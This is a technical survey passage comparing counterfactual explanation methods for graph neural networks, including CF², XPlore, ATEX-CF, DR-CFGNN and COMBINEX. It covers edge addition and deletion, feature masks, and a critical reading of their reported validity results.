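CF² arguably no longer answers the counterfactual question. Kakkad and colleagues list it among the counterfactual methods, which they define by the smallest change that alters the prediction. But a set that must be sufficient as well as necessary can never be smaller than the smallest necessary set, and is often larger. On Tree-Cycles, CF-GNNExplainer changed every prediction with 3.4 edges, while CF² marked 5.8. On Mutag₀, CF² marked almost twice as many bonds as CF-GNNExplainer, and its PN was one percentage point higher. Yao and Zhao found the same tendency when they adapted the CF² objective to graphs with several types of edge. On ACM, the adapted CF² changed the prediction for 21.6% of nodes, the same share as their own edge-level method, which has no sufficiency term, but it deleted 19.5% of the neighbourhood's edges where theirs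 deleted 15.9%. On their version of Cora, it changed 45.8% of predictions and deleted 34.2% of the edges, while their method changed 45.2% and deleted 30.5%.

The smallest set of deletions that changes a prediction may show only a fragment of the cause, and an arbitrary one. Nitrobenzene has nine bonds, not counting those to hydrogen. If a model's prediction depends on all nine, deleting any one of them changes it, and which one is deleted depends on the details of the search. *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* compares masks trained with a necessity term, a sufficiency term, or both. On one molecule, the necessity mask marked only the benzene ring, the sufficiency mask marked almost the whole graph, and the mask trained with both terms marked the ring and an attached NH₂ group.

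In the same experiments, training for sufficiency as well as necessity did not always make explanations less necessary. After thresholding on the full mutagenicity dataset, removing the explanation changed 97.9% of predictions when NSEG was trained for both properties, but only 75.3% when it was trained for necessity alone. On Tree-Cycles, the figures were 24.8% for both properties and 49.5% for necessity alone. Larger explanations may account for the first result, and the conversion to whole edges for the second.

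The objection is right that CF² returns a pattern the prediction depends on, which a user should not mistake for the smallest edit that would change the prediction. A purely counterfactual loss is better for finding that edit, as in the FFmpeg example. The reply is right that a minimal edit should not be presented as the reason for the prediction. Sarvmaili avoids the compromise by training a separate mask for each question on the same model. The factual masks kept an average of 8.6% to 15.5% of the edges, depending on the dataset. The search for a counterfactual within a limited number of deletions succeeded for 4.8% to 67.6% of the molecules.

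Searching inside a CF² explanation, as Chu and colleagues do with their eight edges, gives both answers with less computation. For fifteen marked bonds, an exhaustive search would take about half a minute at one millisecond per run. Like the search inside a SubgraphX explanation, it can miss a smaller change elsewhere in the graph that flips the prediction.

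## Masks that can add edges

Deleting edges cannot change every prediction. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a loan applicant, Alice, in a synthetic social network. Applicants get a loan if their income is above 5 and they have more than three connections. Alice has an income of 6 but only three connections, so the model rejects her. Removing connections would take her further from approval, but adding one would get her the loan.

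Trees pose the same problem. A tree is a connected graph without cycles, and deleting its edges leaves only smaller trees. If a model correctly distinguishes trees from graphs with cycles, deleting edges can never change its prediction from "tree" to "cycle", but adding an edge between any two unlinked nodes does, because it creates a cycle. In both examples, the original class depends on a property that deleting edges cannot remove ("at most three connections" or "no cycles").

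Added edges can also point to gaps in the data. Villia and colleagues describe a network of drug interactions in which a model predicts that drugs A and B are safe together. Such networks are incomplete because nobody can test every combination on patients. If adding an interaction between A and a third drug, C, changes the prediction to a raised risk of hypersensitivity, a doctor whose patient already takes C has a reason to investigate. An explanation that only deletes edges could not have provided that reason.

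### Why a multiplicative mask can only delete

A mask $P$ that multiplies the adjacency matrix produces the edited graph $\bar A_{ij}=P_{ij}A_{ij}$. By the chain rule, the slope of the loss with respect to one mask entry is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial P_{ij}}=\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\bar A_{ij}}\cdot\frac{\partial\bar A_{ij}}{\partial P_{ij}}=\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\bar A_{ij}}\cdot A_{ij}.$$

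Where there is no edge, $A_{ij}=0$, so the gradient with respect to the mask entry is zero and gradient descent never changes that entry. With a sigmoid or a straight-through estimator, the gradient is still zero, because these only multiply it by further factors.

The first factor, the slope with respect to the edited graph, is usually not zero. Suppose the four-node graph has a fifth node, $d$, with the feature −2 and no links. The derivative from the earlier example also applies to a possible edge between $t$ and $d$. At weight 0, the score changes with that edge's weight at a rate of

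$$0.0625-0.0884+0.5\cdot(-2)\approx-1.026.$$

The slope for the edge to $d$, −1.026, is about twice as steep as the slope for the edge to $a$, 0.504. Adding the full edge to $d$ lowers the score from 0.457 to −0.2, so this one addition is a counterfactual. A multiplicative mask cannot find it, because the mask multiplies the slope for that edge by zero.

### A trainable matrix that contains the graph

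De Sanctis and colleagues derive the same zero gradient and remove it by swapping the roles of the two matrices. In their method, XPlore, the trainable matrix $M$ itself contains the graph, and the fixed matrix that it multiplies consists entirely of ones. The derivative is then 1 for every pair of nodes, whether or not an edge joins them. The search starts from

$$M=A+\varepsilon+\Gamma,$$

and each round places an edge wherever $\sigma(M_{ij})\geq0.5$, adds the self-loops, and runs the explained model. Otherwise the loop follows CF-GNNExplainer, with straight-through gradients and a record of the closest counterfactual so far. XPlore also has variants that change node features.

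The noise $\varepsilon$ comes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1. It prevents pairs of nodes in equivalent positions from receiving identical gradients and changing in the same way. $\Gamma$ is an optional matrix of prior weights between −1 and 1 that makes particular edges more or less likely from the start. A user who wants a counterfactual to contain a certain edge can give that pair of nodes a high weight.

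The starting values make additions much easier than deletions. An existing edge starts near 1, as in CF-GNNExplainer, but an absent edge starts near 0, which is the threshold. Without prior weights, the noise places about half of the absent edges in the first candidate graph. A tree with 28 nodes has 27 edges and 351 unlinked pairs, so its first candidate graph would contain about 175 extra edges.

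In the five-node example, suppose the noise sets the number for $t$ and $d$ to −0.05 and the other pairs keep their original state. At a learning rate of 0.1, the edge to $d$ appears after six steps, whereas deleting the edge to $a$ took 223. De Sanctis and colleagues found 50 iterations best, which would be too few for that deletion. Setting the prior weight of every absent edge to −1 could correct the imbalance by putting additions as far from the threshold as deletions. De Sanctis and colleagues tried values of 0, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 for absent edges, and report that 0.01 can produce more counterfactuals than 0, but with more edits.

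A code listing in the paper's appendix omits the sigmoid and compares each number directly with 0.5, so both kinds of edit would start equally far from the threshold. It is unclear which version produced the published results, although the size of the counterfactuals fits the version with the sigmoid better.

De Sanctis and colleagues also derive a condition for continuous edge weights. An absent edge is added only if adding it lowers the prediction loss at a rate above $\beta$, and an existing edge is deleted only if weakening it does the same. In the example, the rates are 0.398 for adding the edge to $d$ and 0.196 for deleting the edge to $a$. Both rates exceed $\beta=0.1$, but neither exceeds $\beta=0.5$, the value De Sanctis and colleagues recommend. The thresholded search can still make both edits at $\beta=0.5$, because its distance term has zero gradient until the graph differs from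 the original.

### XPlore on 18 datasets

De Sanctis and colleagues compared XPlore with six other methods on 13 real and five synthetic datasets for graph classification. XPlore had the highest validity on 17 of the 18, including two ties, and reached 100% on ten. The exception was IMDB, a set of film collaboration networks, where XPlore reached 78.8% and RSGG-CE reached 86.1%. RSGG-CE trains a generative network that can add and delete edges. On average, XPlore's validity was 15.1 percentage points above that of the best competing method on each dataset.

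These results come from the full method, which also changes node features. For 14 datasets, De Sanctis and colleagues also report a variant that edits only edges. The table gives its validity on ten of them, in percent, alongside that of CF-GNNExplainer:

| Dataset | CF-GNNExplainer | XPlore, edges only |
|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles (synthetic) | 50.0 | 99.7 |
| Tree-Grid (synthetic) | 49.9 | 99.7 |
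| BZR (molecules) | 19.8 | 98.5 |
| COX2 (molecules) | 22.1 | 99.4 |
| MUTAG (188 molecules) | 10.1 | 45.7 |
| BBBP (molecules) | 22.3 | 38.9 |
| ENZYMES (proteins) | 68.3 | 76.5 |
| TRIANGLES (synthetic) | 37.1 | 39.9 |
| PROTEINS | 16.4 | 17.1 |
| AIDS (molecules) | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The gains range from almost nothing to nearly 80 points. On PROTEINS and AIDS, the ability to add edges made almost no difference. The full method's much higher validity on these datasets came from changing features.

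De Sanctis and colleagues report in their appendix that CF-GNNExplainer, which scored 50% on Tree-Cycles, found counterfactuals only for the trees. This version of the dataset contains 5,000 graphs with an average of 28 nodes, some of them trees and the rest graphs with cycles. CF-GNNExplainer changed the prediction for the trees to "cycle" without creating a cycle. The 50% is therefore not direct evidence that deletion cannot reach one of the classes, since a deletion-only method should fail on the trees and succeed on the graphs with cycles, where cutting one edge in each ring leaves a tree.

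The reported edit sizes suggest how this happened. De Sanctis and colleagues divide the number of edits by the size of the original graph, which appears to mean its nodes plus its edges. For a tree with 28 nodes and 27 edges, deleting every edge gives 27/55, or 0.491, which is the average they report for CF², with a standard deviation of 0.000. On Tree-Grid, whose trees have 64 nodes, the same calculation gives 63/127, or 0.496, which also matches. The value for CF-GNNExplainer on Tree-Cycles is 0.745, more than deletions alone could produce. It fits 27 deletions plus 28 self-loops counted as half an edge each, since $(27+14)/55=0.745$.

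Both methods therefore seem to have deleted every edge of every tree for which they found a counterfactual. If the model classifies a graph without edges as "cycle", deleting every edge changes the prediction for all trees and for none of the graphs with cycles. It would also explain why the two methods have the same validity, to two decimal places, on 14 of the 18 datasets. Each figure would be the share of graphs whose class differs from the one the model assigns to a graph without edges.

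So one class was not reached, but probably because of the search rather than an inherent limit of deletion. The model classified every test graph correctly, so it would most likely recognise the tree left after cutting each ring. Lucic and colleagues also designed CF-GNNExplainer for single nodes, not whole graphs. XPlore's lead in this comparison is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform against a careful search for deletions.

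XPlore's counterfactuals on Tree-Cycles are far from minimal. Their average edit size is 2.7 by the same measure, or about 150 edits to a graph with 28 edges, although adding a single edge to any tree creates a cycle. The noise would add a similar number of extra edges, 175, to the first candidate graph, so the search may often stop at a graph that still contains many of them.

### The number of possible edges

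A graph with $n$ nodes has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs of nodes, so the number of possible additions grows roughly with the square of $n$. Cora has about 5,400 edges but 3,665,278 pairs. Ogbn-arxiv, a citation network of 169,343 papers that Zhang and colleagues used, has about 14.3 billion pairs. Storing one four-byte number per pair would take 57 gigabytes, not counting gradients.

De Sanctis and colleagues state that XPlore's running time is linear in the number of edges. This holds for message passing on a sparse graph, but the trainable matrix has a cell for every pair of nodes, and each round compares every cell with the threshold. The graphs they used for graph classification were small, averaging 4 to 78 nodes depending on the dataset.

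A search for edges to delete can be limited to the target's computation neighbourhood, but a search for edges to add cannot, because a new edge can connect the target to any node in the graph and bring that node's neighbours into the computation. If only edges at the target can be added, Cora has about 2,700 candidates. If any unlinked pair can be connected, there are about 6.7 trillion ways to add two edges, and testing them all at one millisecond per run of the model would take more than 200 years.

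Ma, Takigawa and Yamamoto (2025) limit the candidates in advance in C2Explainer, a mask method that can edit both edges and features under constraints set by the user. Villia and colleagues describe its additions as restricted to a predefined supergraph, a larger graph that contains the original. With a supergraph $A^{+}$, the zero-gradient argument takes the form

$$\bar A=P\odot A^{+},\qquad \frac{\partial\bar A_{ij}}{\partial P_{ij}}=A^{+}_{ij}.$$

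The mask can now add any edge in the supergraph and no others. The formula gives an ordinary deletion mask if $A^{+}$ is the original graph, and XPlore's unrestricted search if $A^{+}$ contains every possible edge. A supergraph between these extremes can rule out edits that make no sense, such as a citation from an old paper to a newer one. The result depends on the choice of supergraph, because the search cannot find a counterfactual that needs an edge outside it.

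### Signed weights in ATEX-CF

ATEX-CF, by Zhang and colleagues, draws its candidate edges for addition from research on adversarial attacks, which are small edits that make a model misclassify its input. Attacks on GNNs often add edges, so researchers have had to find promising ones among the many possible node pairs. ATEX-CF uses an existing attack method to propose a short list of new edges for each target node. Its candidates for deletion are the existing edges within L + 1 hops of that node, where L is the number of layers in the GNN.

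For each candidate $e$, the sign of the trainable number $M_e$, which starts at 0, distinguishes an addition from a deletion:

$$\Delta A_e=\begin{cases}+1&\text{if }M_e>0.5\\-1&\text{if }M_e<-0.5\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In effect, the edited graph is $A+\Delta A$. Because the edits are added to $A$ rather than multiplied by it, the slope has no factor of $A_{ij}$ that could make it zero. In the five-node example, the slope of the prediction loss is −0.398 for the edge between $t$ and $d$ and 0.196 for the edge between $t$ and $a$. Gradient descent therefore raises the number for the $t$–$d$ edge towards an addition and lowers the number for the $t$–$a$ edge towards a deletion. Unlike in XPlore, both numbers start at the same distance from their thresholds.

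For the edge to $c$, the slope is −0.113, so its mask value would rise towards adding an edge that already exists. An implementation has to ignore such edits, or they could use up part of the limited edit budget. The loss also penalises changes in node degree and local clustering, which is meant to keep the edited graph realistic.

Zhang and colleagues compared ATEX-CF with nine other methods on six datasets, allowing each at most five edits. They ranked the methods on five measures, including the share of changed predictions, the number of edits and the running time, and averaged the ranks. These are the results for the methods designed for counterfactuals, where lower is better:

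| Method | Can add edges | Changed predictions | Number of edits | Time | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATEX-CF | yes | 1.2 | 1.0 | 7.3 | 2.40 |
| CF-GNNExplainer | no | 4.7 | 2.0 | 9.5 | 4.67 |
| InduCE | yes | 6.3 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 5.67 |
| C2Explainer | yes | 5.0 | 5.7 | 8.7 | 6.27 |
| CF² | no | 7.0 | 6.7 | 7.8 | 6.83 |

ATEX-CF ranked first, or tied for first, in 20 of the 30 combinations of dataset and measure. Its weak point was running time. Ranks don't show how large the differences were, and the overall score gives a few seconds of running time the same weight as the share of explained nodes.

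ATEX-CF seems to benefit from combining a good list of candidates with a search that uses few of them. The ability to add edges does not explain its lead by itself, since InduCE and C2Explainer can also add them but ranked below CF-GNNExplainer on changed predictions and overall. The two attack methods in the comparison did better than InduCE and C2Explainer on changed predictions, with ranks of 3.3 and 4.8, but had the worst ranks for the number of edits.

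### Unequal costs for adding and deleting

Adding an edge can be harder to justify than deleting one. Two published papers, for example, cannot acquire a new citation between them. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested a budget in which an addition costs $C$ times as much as a deletion:

$$C\cdot(\text{additions})+(\text{deletions})\leq\kappa.$$

They explained the predictions of a GCN on Cora with a budget of $\kappa=20$ and obtained the following results:

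| Cost of an addition | Changed predictions | Average additions | Average deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.77 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 70% | 0.65 | 1.17 |
| 15 | 69% | 0.60 | 1.16 |
| 20 | 54% | 0.49 | 0.93 |
| 21 | 42% | 0 | 1.78 |

Raising the cost of an addition from 1 to 15 changes little, because a typical explanation contains fewer than two edits and the budget still has room for one addition and several deletions. At a cost of 20, one addition uses the whole budget, leaving none for deletions. At 21, additions are impossible. The drop at the end therefore reflects forbidding additions more than gradually raising their cost. By this measure, allowing additions raises the share of changed predictions on Cora from 42% to 70%.

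In a comparison by Villia and colleagues, by contrast, CF-GNNExplainer changed the prediction for every test node on Cora by deletion alone, with an average of 2.7 edits. The studies used different trained models and test nodes, so their figures do not strictly contradict each other, but 42% is not a general limit on what deletions can achieve on Cora.

Deletion alone also reached 100% validity in their tests on BA-Shapes and PubMed, another citation network. On Tree-Cycles, where the task is to predict whether a node belongs to a ring, CF-GNNExplainer reached 39% and CF² reached 35%. This graph has 871 nodes, which fits a full binary tree of 511 nodes and 60 rings of six. About 41% of the nodes would then lie on a ring. Low validity would be expected if deleting edges can take a node out of a ring but cannot put one in. This low validity would also be consistent with the 100% that Tan and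 colleagues reported for CF-GNNExplainer on Tree-Cycles if they explained only nodes on rings.

D4Explainer, which generates edited graphs with a diffusion model and can add edges, reached 100% on the same nodes with an average of 1.3 edits. So this version of Tree-Cycles is better evidence for an unreachable class than the 50% in De Sanctis and colleagues' comparison.

Additions seem to matter more when the model classifies whole graphs. In Villia and colleagues' tests on two datasets of sentences represented as graphs of words, CF² changed only 1% and 6% of the predictions. An exhaustive search of up to two deletions and two additions changed 44% and 54%, even though some runs hit the time limit before finishing.

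### Link prediction as a filter

*A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* presents DR-CFGNN, a method that uses link prediction to choose which edges to add. Link prediction estimates which absent edges are likely to exist, for instance which two people in a social network know each other. After making deletions within SubgraphX's subgraph, DR-CFGNN uses these predictions to find edges that could complete a different pattern.

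The link predictor is a second neural network, separate from the explained model. A GCN computes a vector $z_i$ for each node, and a small network turns the vectors of two nodes into the probability of an edge between them:

$$m_{ij}=\sigma\big(\mathrm{MLP}([z_i,\,z_j])\big).$$

During training, some of the edges in each graph are hidden and mixed with randomly chosen node pairs that have no edge, and the network learns to tell the two apart. It needs training only once per dataset, after which it can score every absent edge of a new graph in one pass. DR-CFGNN keeps the edges that score above a threshold, which is between 0.8 and 0.9 on the synthetic datasets and 0.6 on the real ones. It then tries random combinations of these edges, together with the deletions, on the model being explained.

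The link predictor still has to score a quadratic number of node pairs, but the computationally intensive search over combinations is limited to those that pass the filter. The filter also changes which edges can be added, because the link predictor favours edges that resemble those in the data rather than edges that change the prediction, as a gradient mask does. It can therefore reject an edge that would change the prediction by itself because no similar edge occurs in the training graphs. This may suit a user who wants realistic edits, but the method cannot guarantee the smallest counterfactual.

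In an optional version, the predictor also receives the user's target class, so its scores depend on that target. One synthetic dataset contains rings of five nodes, house shapes, and cliques, in which every node is linked to every other. Turning a ring into a house takes one added edge, and turning it into a clique takes five. When the researchers specified the clique, more edges passed the threshold, and the counterfactuals sometimes included four or five added edges. This did not happen when they specified the house.

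DR-CFGNN found counterfactuals for 79% to 81% of the molecules in BBBP, a dataset on whether compounds can enter the brain, with about three edits each. D4Explainer reached 90% with more than ten edits, and CF² reached 22% with two. The exhaustive search matched or exceeded DR-CFGNN's validity on six of the seven datasets and needed fewer edits on all seven. It was not always slower, taking 43 seconds per graph on BBBP, while DR-CFGNN took 6 seconds plus 55 for SubgraphX.

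The filter's clearest advantage was that more of the edits touched the planted pattern that determines the class. On the synthetic datasets, 86% to 98% of DR-CFGNN's edits did so, compared with 24% to 65% for the exhaustive search. Evidently, many of the smallest edits that change a prediction have little to do with the pattern the model was supposed to learn.

Even a mask that can add or delete any edge cannot build every pattern, because the nodes stay fixed. Tan and colleagues selected mutagenic molecules that contain nitrobenzene, and in each one, deleting a single bond changed the prediction from mutagenic to non-mutagenic. They did not try to change predictions the other way. Building nitrobenzene would generally require new atoms, and an edge mask can only connect existing atoms.

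## Masks over node features

A class can change while every edge stays the same. De Sanctis and colleagues give the example of benzene, which becomes a positively charged ion when it loses an electron, although its ring of carbon atoms stays the same. In the social network of loan applicants, where approval requires an income above 5 and more than three connections, someone with ten connections and an income of 4 needs a higher income to be approved. In both cases, the counterfactual has to alter the feature matrix $X$ rather than the adjacency matrix.

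Zhang and colleagues sort counterfactual methods by whether they edit edges, node features or the set of nodes. Among the methods that edit features, the term "feature mask" covers two operations. A gate multiplies a feature by a number between 0 and 1, as an edge mask does. A perturbation has no such limit, and either adds a number to the feature or multiplies it by any factor:

$$\text{gate: }x'=m\,x,\;\;0\le m\le 1\qquad\text{shift: }x'=x+p\qquad\text{free rescaling: }x'=n\,x.$$

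### What gates and perturbations can reach

Suppose the features of a paper record whether it contains the words "neural", "database" and "protein", and its row in $X$ is $(1,0,1)$. Gates can erase "neural" or "protein", but no gate can add "database", because any multiple of 0 is 0. As with absent edges, the slope of the loss with respect to that gate is zero because it contains $x$ as a factor. Free rescaling can produce a row that describes no real paper, such as $(1.8,0,-0.4)$, but it also leaves the second entry at 0, so only a shift can add "database".

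A gate can only lower the applicant's income of 4. A factor of 1.3 or a shift of 1.2 raises it to 5.2, which is enough for approval. An applicant with no income would need a shift.

Masking a feature sets it to 0, and the meaning of 0 depends on the data. It can mean that a word is absent or that an atom has no charge. If a dataset records income in standard deviations from the mean, 0 is the average income, so masking a value of −1.5 raises the applicant's income to the average. GNNExplainer avoids this problem by replacing masked features with random values from the data.

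Shifts cause a different problem with one-hot codes, which have one column per category and a single 1 in each row. If the columns stand for carbon, nitrogen and oxygen, a carbon atom is $(1,0,0)$. A gate can only turn it into $(0,0,0)$, which represents no element. A shift can turn it into nitrogen, $(0,1,0)$, but the search may stop at a value such as $(0.7,0.6,0)$. Rounding each entry separately gives $(1,1,0)$, which marks the atom as both carbon and nitrogen. A method can prevent this by treating the columns as a single choice, for example by setting the largest entry to 1 and the others to 0.

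On the four-node graph, the score depends on the features in a simple way:

$$s=\frac{x_t}{4}+\frac{x_a+x_b+x_c}{\sqrt 8}.$$

Node $a$ has feature 2, and a gate on that feature changes the prediction once the gate falls below about 0.354. Closing the gate completely does not have quite the same effect as deleting the edge to $a$, because $a$ still counts towards the degree of $t$.

### How COMBINEX changes edges and features together

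*COMBINEX* (Giorgi, Silvestri and Tolomei, 2025) extends CF-GNNExplainer with feature perturbations. For edges, it uses the same sigmoid and threshold as CF-GNNExplainer and still only deletes edges. Because COMBINEX stores one number per edge instead of a full matrix, it took 7.7 seconds per explanation on CiteSeer, compared with 45.6 seconds for CF-GNNExplainer.

A separate matrix $P$ holds one number for each feature of each node. All of them start at 0, so the features are unchanged at first. The user specifies which columns are discrete and gives the lowest and highest allowed value for each column. For a feature that is either 0 or 1, and for a continuous feature with the range from $r_{\min}$ to $r_{\max}$, the new values are

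$$x'=\mathrm{clamp}\big(x+\tanh(p),\,0,\,1\big),\qquad x'=\mathrm{clamp}\big(x+p,\;r_{\min},\,r_{\max}\big).$$

The tanh function squeezes $p$ into the range from −1 to 1, just enough to turn a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. The clamp replaces any value outside the allowed range with the nearest limit. At $p=0.6$, an absent word has a soft value of 0.54, which becomes 1 when COMBINEX converts discrete features to whole numbers. This conversion has to round to the nearest whole number, because truncating would turn every such value back into 0.

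Clamping can also freeze an entry. If $p$ falls below 0 for a word that is already absent, the slope of the clamped value with respect to $p$ is zero from then on. The limits apply to each column separately, so they keep every entry of a one-hot code valid but don't ensure that the row contains exactly one 1.

Training uses the soft values. Giorgi and colleagues write that the final counterfactual consists of the rounded features and whole edges, but their printed algorithm tests and stores the soft graph. An implementation that followed the algorithm would again have the relaxation gap, in the words as well as the edges.

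The loss is

$$\mathcal L=\eta\,\mathcal L_{CE}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal L_E+\alpha\,\mathcal L_X.$$

The cross-entropy $\mathcal L_{CE}$ pushes the prediction towards a target class, and $\eta$ sets this term to zero once the model predicts that class. $\mathcal L_E$ sums how far each edge's sigmoid value is below 1. $\mathcal L_X$ penalizes feature changes, using an L1 loss (based on absolute differences) for discrete features and a mean squared error for continuous ones. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between the edge and feature penalties.

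Absolute and squared differences favour different explanations. Two ways of bringing the score of $t$ down to 0 on the four-node graph show this:

| Feature changes | Sum of absolute changes | Sum of squared changes |
|---|---|---|
| −1.29 at one neighbour | 1.29 | 1.67 |
| −0.37 at each neighbour, −0.26 at $t$ | 1.37 | 0.48 |

The absolute loss is lower for a single large change, while the squared loss is lower for many small ones. Concentrated changes are clearly better for words, since half a word means nothing. For continuous features, the squared loss can produce an explanation that slightly changes almost every feature, which may be hard to read.

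### COMBINEX in experiments

Giorgi and colleagues tested node classification on 13 datasets, including Cora, CiteSeer, PubMed and three networks of university web pages. Others contain links between Wikipedia pages, links between Facebook users, and molecules and proteins adapted from graph classification. They also classified whole graphs from four datasets: AIDS, Proteins, Enzymes and COIL-DEL, which represents photographs of 100 objects as graphs. They explained three types of model, GCN, GraphConv and ChebNet, each with three hidden layers. COMBINEX ran for 500 rounds with a learning rate of 0.1.

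With a GCN, COMBINEX changed every prediction on Cora and CiteSeer, while CF-GNNExplainer changed 16.5% and 10.8%, respectively. The comparison probably understates how well edge deletion can work, since Villia and colleagues reached 100% on Cora with CF-GNNExplainer. Giorgi and colleagues, who ran the comparison, observe that some explainers' performance depends on how far the explained model has been trained.

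The text of *COMBINEX* reports perfect validity on all datasets and models, but its tables show exceptions. On PubMed, validity was about 65% with a GCN and 87% to 91% with GraphConv. On the Wikipedia network with GraphConv, two variants reached only 13% and 16%.

Changing features at random worked surprisingly well. On PubMed, it matched COMBINEX with a GCN, at 66% validity, and beat it with ChebNet, at 99.8% against 73% for the best COMBINEX variant. On the AIDS molecules with a GCN, both methods changed every prediction, but COMBINEX altered 8.7% of the feature entries and the random method 52%. Training the perturbation therefore sometimes helped mainly by making the change smaller, rather than by raising validity.

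The PubMed results also show that a count of changed entries can mislead. COMBINEX changed 10.7% of the entries and the random method only 3.2%, but COMBINEX stayed much closer to typical data. The distance between the graph's embedding (a vector that summarises it) and the dataset's average embedding was about 0.1 for COMBINEX and 1.7 for the random method. PubMed's features are continuous word weights, so this is the pattern of many small changes that a squared loss tends to produce.

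Most of the ChebNet results reveal little about the relative merits of edges and features. A ChebNet layer computes

$$H=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}T_k(\tilde L)\,X\,\Theta_k,\qquad T_0(\tilde L)=I,$$

where $\tilde L$ is a matrix derived from the graph's edges, $T_k$ is a polynomial and $\Theta_k$ contains trained weights. Giorgi and colleagues set $K=1$, which they describe as similar to a GCN. By this formula, however, only the term $X\Theta_0$ remains, and it does not involve the edges. A node's prediction then depends on its own features alone, and no edge edit can change it.

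The node-classification results fit this reading. With ChebNet, all four methods that change only edges had zero validity on the three citation networks, a karate club's friendship network and a network of actors. CF², which can also mask features, reached 9% to 21%. The formula does not explain the graph-classification results, where CF-GNNExplainer changed 24% of ChebNet's predictions on the AIDS dataset.

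COMBINEX hardly used its edge mask. On Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, the share of deleted edges rounds to zero in every variant, and the highest average on the graph-classification datasets was 5.8%. This may be partly because an edge's value has to fall from 1 to 0 before the edge disappears, whereas a feature's soft value responds from the first step. So these experiments support feature perturbation much more than the balance between edges and features that Giorgi and colleagues credit for the results.

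### The changing weight $\alpha$

Giorgi and colleagues compared several schedules for $\alpha$. These are the results for the GCN on CiteSeer, where every variant had a validity of 100%:

| Variant | Value of $\alpha$ | Feature entries changed | Distance from average embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features only | 1 | 0.1% | 2.5 |
| Constant | fixed default | 3.1% | 5.6 |
| Linear | falls steadily from 1 to 0 | 9.0% | 11.2 |
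| Cosine | falls from 1 to 0 along a curve | 9.4% | 11.6 |
| Dynamic | 0 if $\mathcal L_E>\mathcal L_X$, otherwise 1 | 9.5% | 11.0 |
| Exponential | falls quickly towards 0 | 31.3% | 27.1 |

CiteSeer has 3,703 word columns, so changing 0.1% of them means changing about four words per paper, and changing 31.3% means about 1,160. An explanation that changes more than a thousand words in each paper has no practical use, even though it counts as fully valid. The feature-only variant had a lower distance than the constant schedule, which Giorgi and colleagues describe as having the lowest.

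The loss may explain why the schedules rank in this order. $\alpha$ multiplies the penalty on feature changes, so a low value weakens that penalty. Under the exponential schedule, the penalty is almost zero for most of the run. The dynamic schedule also starts with no penalty on feature changes, because the soft edge weights already make $\mathcal L_E$ positive while $\mathcal L_X$ is still zero.

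A falling $\alpha$ also distorts the choice of the final result. COMBINEX keeps the counterfactual with the lowest total loss so far, but the weights in that loss change between rounds. Late in the run, when $\alpha$ is close to 0, a candidate with a thousand changed words can have a lower loss than an earlier one with ten. Comparing all candidates with the same fixed weights would avoid this.

Setting $\alpha=1$ removes the loss's penalty for deleting edges. Giorgi and colleagues describe this setting as restricting the search to features, but it does so only if the edge mask is also switched off.

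The order was different on some other datasets. For example, on the Enzymes graphs with a GCN, the feature-only variant altered 57% of the entries, while the constant schedule altered 39%.

### Gated and free features in XPlore

XPlore, whose trainable adjacency matrix can add edges, also has a trainable matrix $\bar N$ with an entry, initially 1, for every feature of every node. The explained model receives $X\odot N$, and De Sanctis and colleagues define $N$ in two ways. In the gated variant, an entry of $N$ is 1 if the corresponding entry of $\bar N$ is at least 0, and 0 otherwise, so the search either keeps or erases each feature value. In the free variant, $N$ is $\bar N$ itself, so the search can multiply a feature value by any number, including a negative one.

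The free variant therefore only rescales the features, so zeros stay at zero. A proof in the appendix adds the matrix to $X$ instead, which would allow zeros to change, but the published algorithm multiplies.

The table gives the validity of each variant in percent. Both feature variants can also add and delete edges.

| Dataset | CF-GNNExplainer | Edges only | Gated features | Free features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
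| Tree-Cycles | 50.0 | 99.7 | 65.6 | 100 |
| Tree-Grid | 49.9 | 99.7 | 100 | 100 |
| BA-Shapes | 44.2 | 94.3 | 100 | 100 |
| MUTAG | 10.1 | 45.7 | 60.1 | 67.6 |
| BZR | 19.8 | 98.5 | 100 | 100 |
| COX2 | 22.1 | 99.4 | 97.9 | 98.1 |
| AIDS | 0.1 | 0.3 | 19.9 | 30.3 |
| BBBP | 22.3 | 38.9 | 38.8 | 79.8 |
| ENZYMES | 68.3 | 76.5 | 99.7 | 98.8 |
| PROTEINS | 16.4 | 17.1 | 65.0 | 65.4 |
| Fingerprint | 24.5 | 26.1 | 98.2 | 94.7 |
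| COLLAB | 52.7 | 55.6 | 100 | 93.4 |
| COLORS-3 | 52.1 | 67.9 | 100 | 94.5 |
| TRIANGLES | 37.1 | 39.9 | 90.4 | 100 |

Average validity over the 14 datasets is 33.5% for CF-GNNExplainer, 61.4% with edge edits alone, 81.1% with gated features and 87.3% with free features. Feature changes make the largest difference on Fingerprint, TRIANGLES and PROTEINS, where edge edits alone achieved little.

Free features did worse than gates on ENZYMES, Fingerprint, COLLAB and COLORS-3. The search must have missed some counterfactuals, because the free variant can set any factor to 0 or 1 and so produce every graph that the gated variant can. It must also have missed some on Tree-Cycles, where adding gates to the edge edits lowered validity from 99.7% to 65.6%, although the search could have left every gate open. The differences between free and gated features may also be partly due to chance or settings,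 because the free method reaches 100% on all four datasets in De Sanctis and colleagues' main comparison.

The meaning of a changed feature is not always clear. In Fingerprint, the features are the coordinates of points on the skin's ridges, so a closed gate moves a point to coordinate 0 instead of removing it. COLLAB, a set of collaboration networks, has no node attributes, so the GNN presumably receives a stand-in, such as a 1 for every researcher. Closing the gate on that 1 stops the researcher's node from contributing a signal, much as it did for $a$ in the four-node example, but the node stays in the network.

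In TRIANGLES, where the task is to count triangles, each node's feature is a one-hot code of its degree. A feature mask can erase or rescale this code without changing the node's edges, which produces a graph whose features contradict its structure. The 60-point gain over edge edits is therefore hard to interpret as an explanation of how the model counts triangles.

### How many edges is a feature change worth?

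A method that changes both edges and features must weigh one kind of change against the other. In COMBINEX, one unit of feature penalty counts as much as $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ units of edge penalty. Under the linear schedule, this ratio falls from 9 after 50 rounds to 1 after 250 and to 1/9 after 450.

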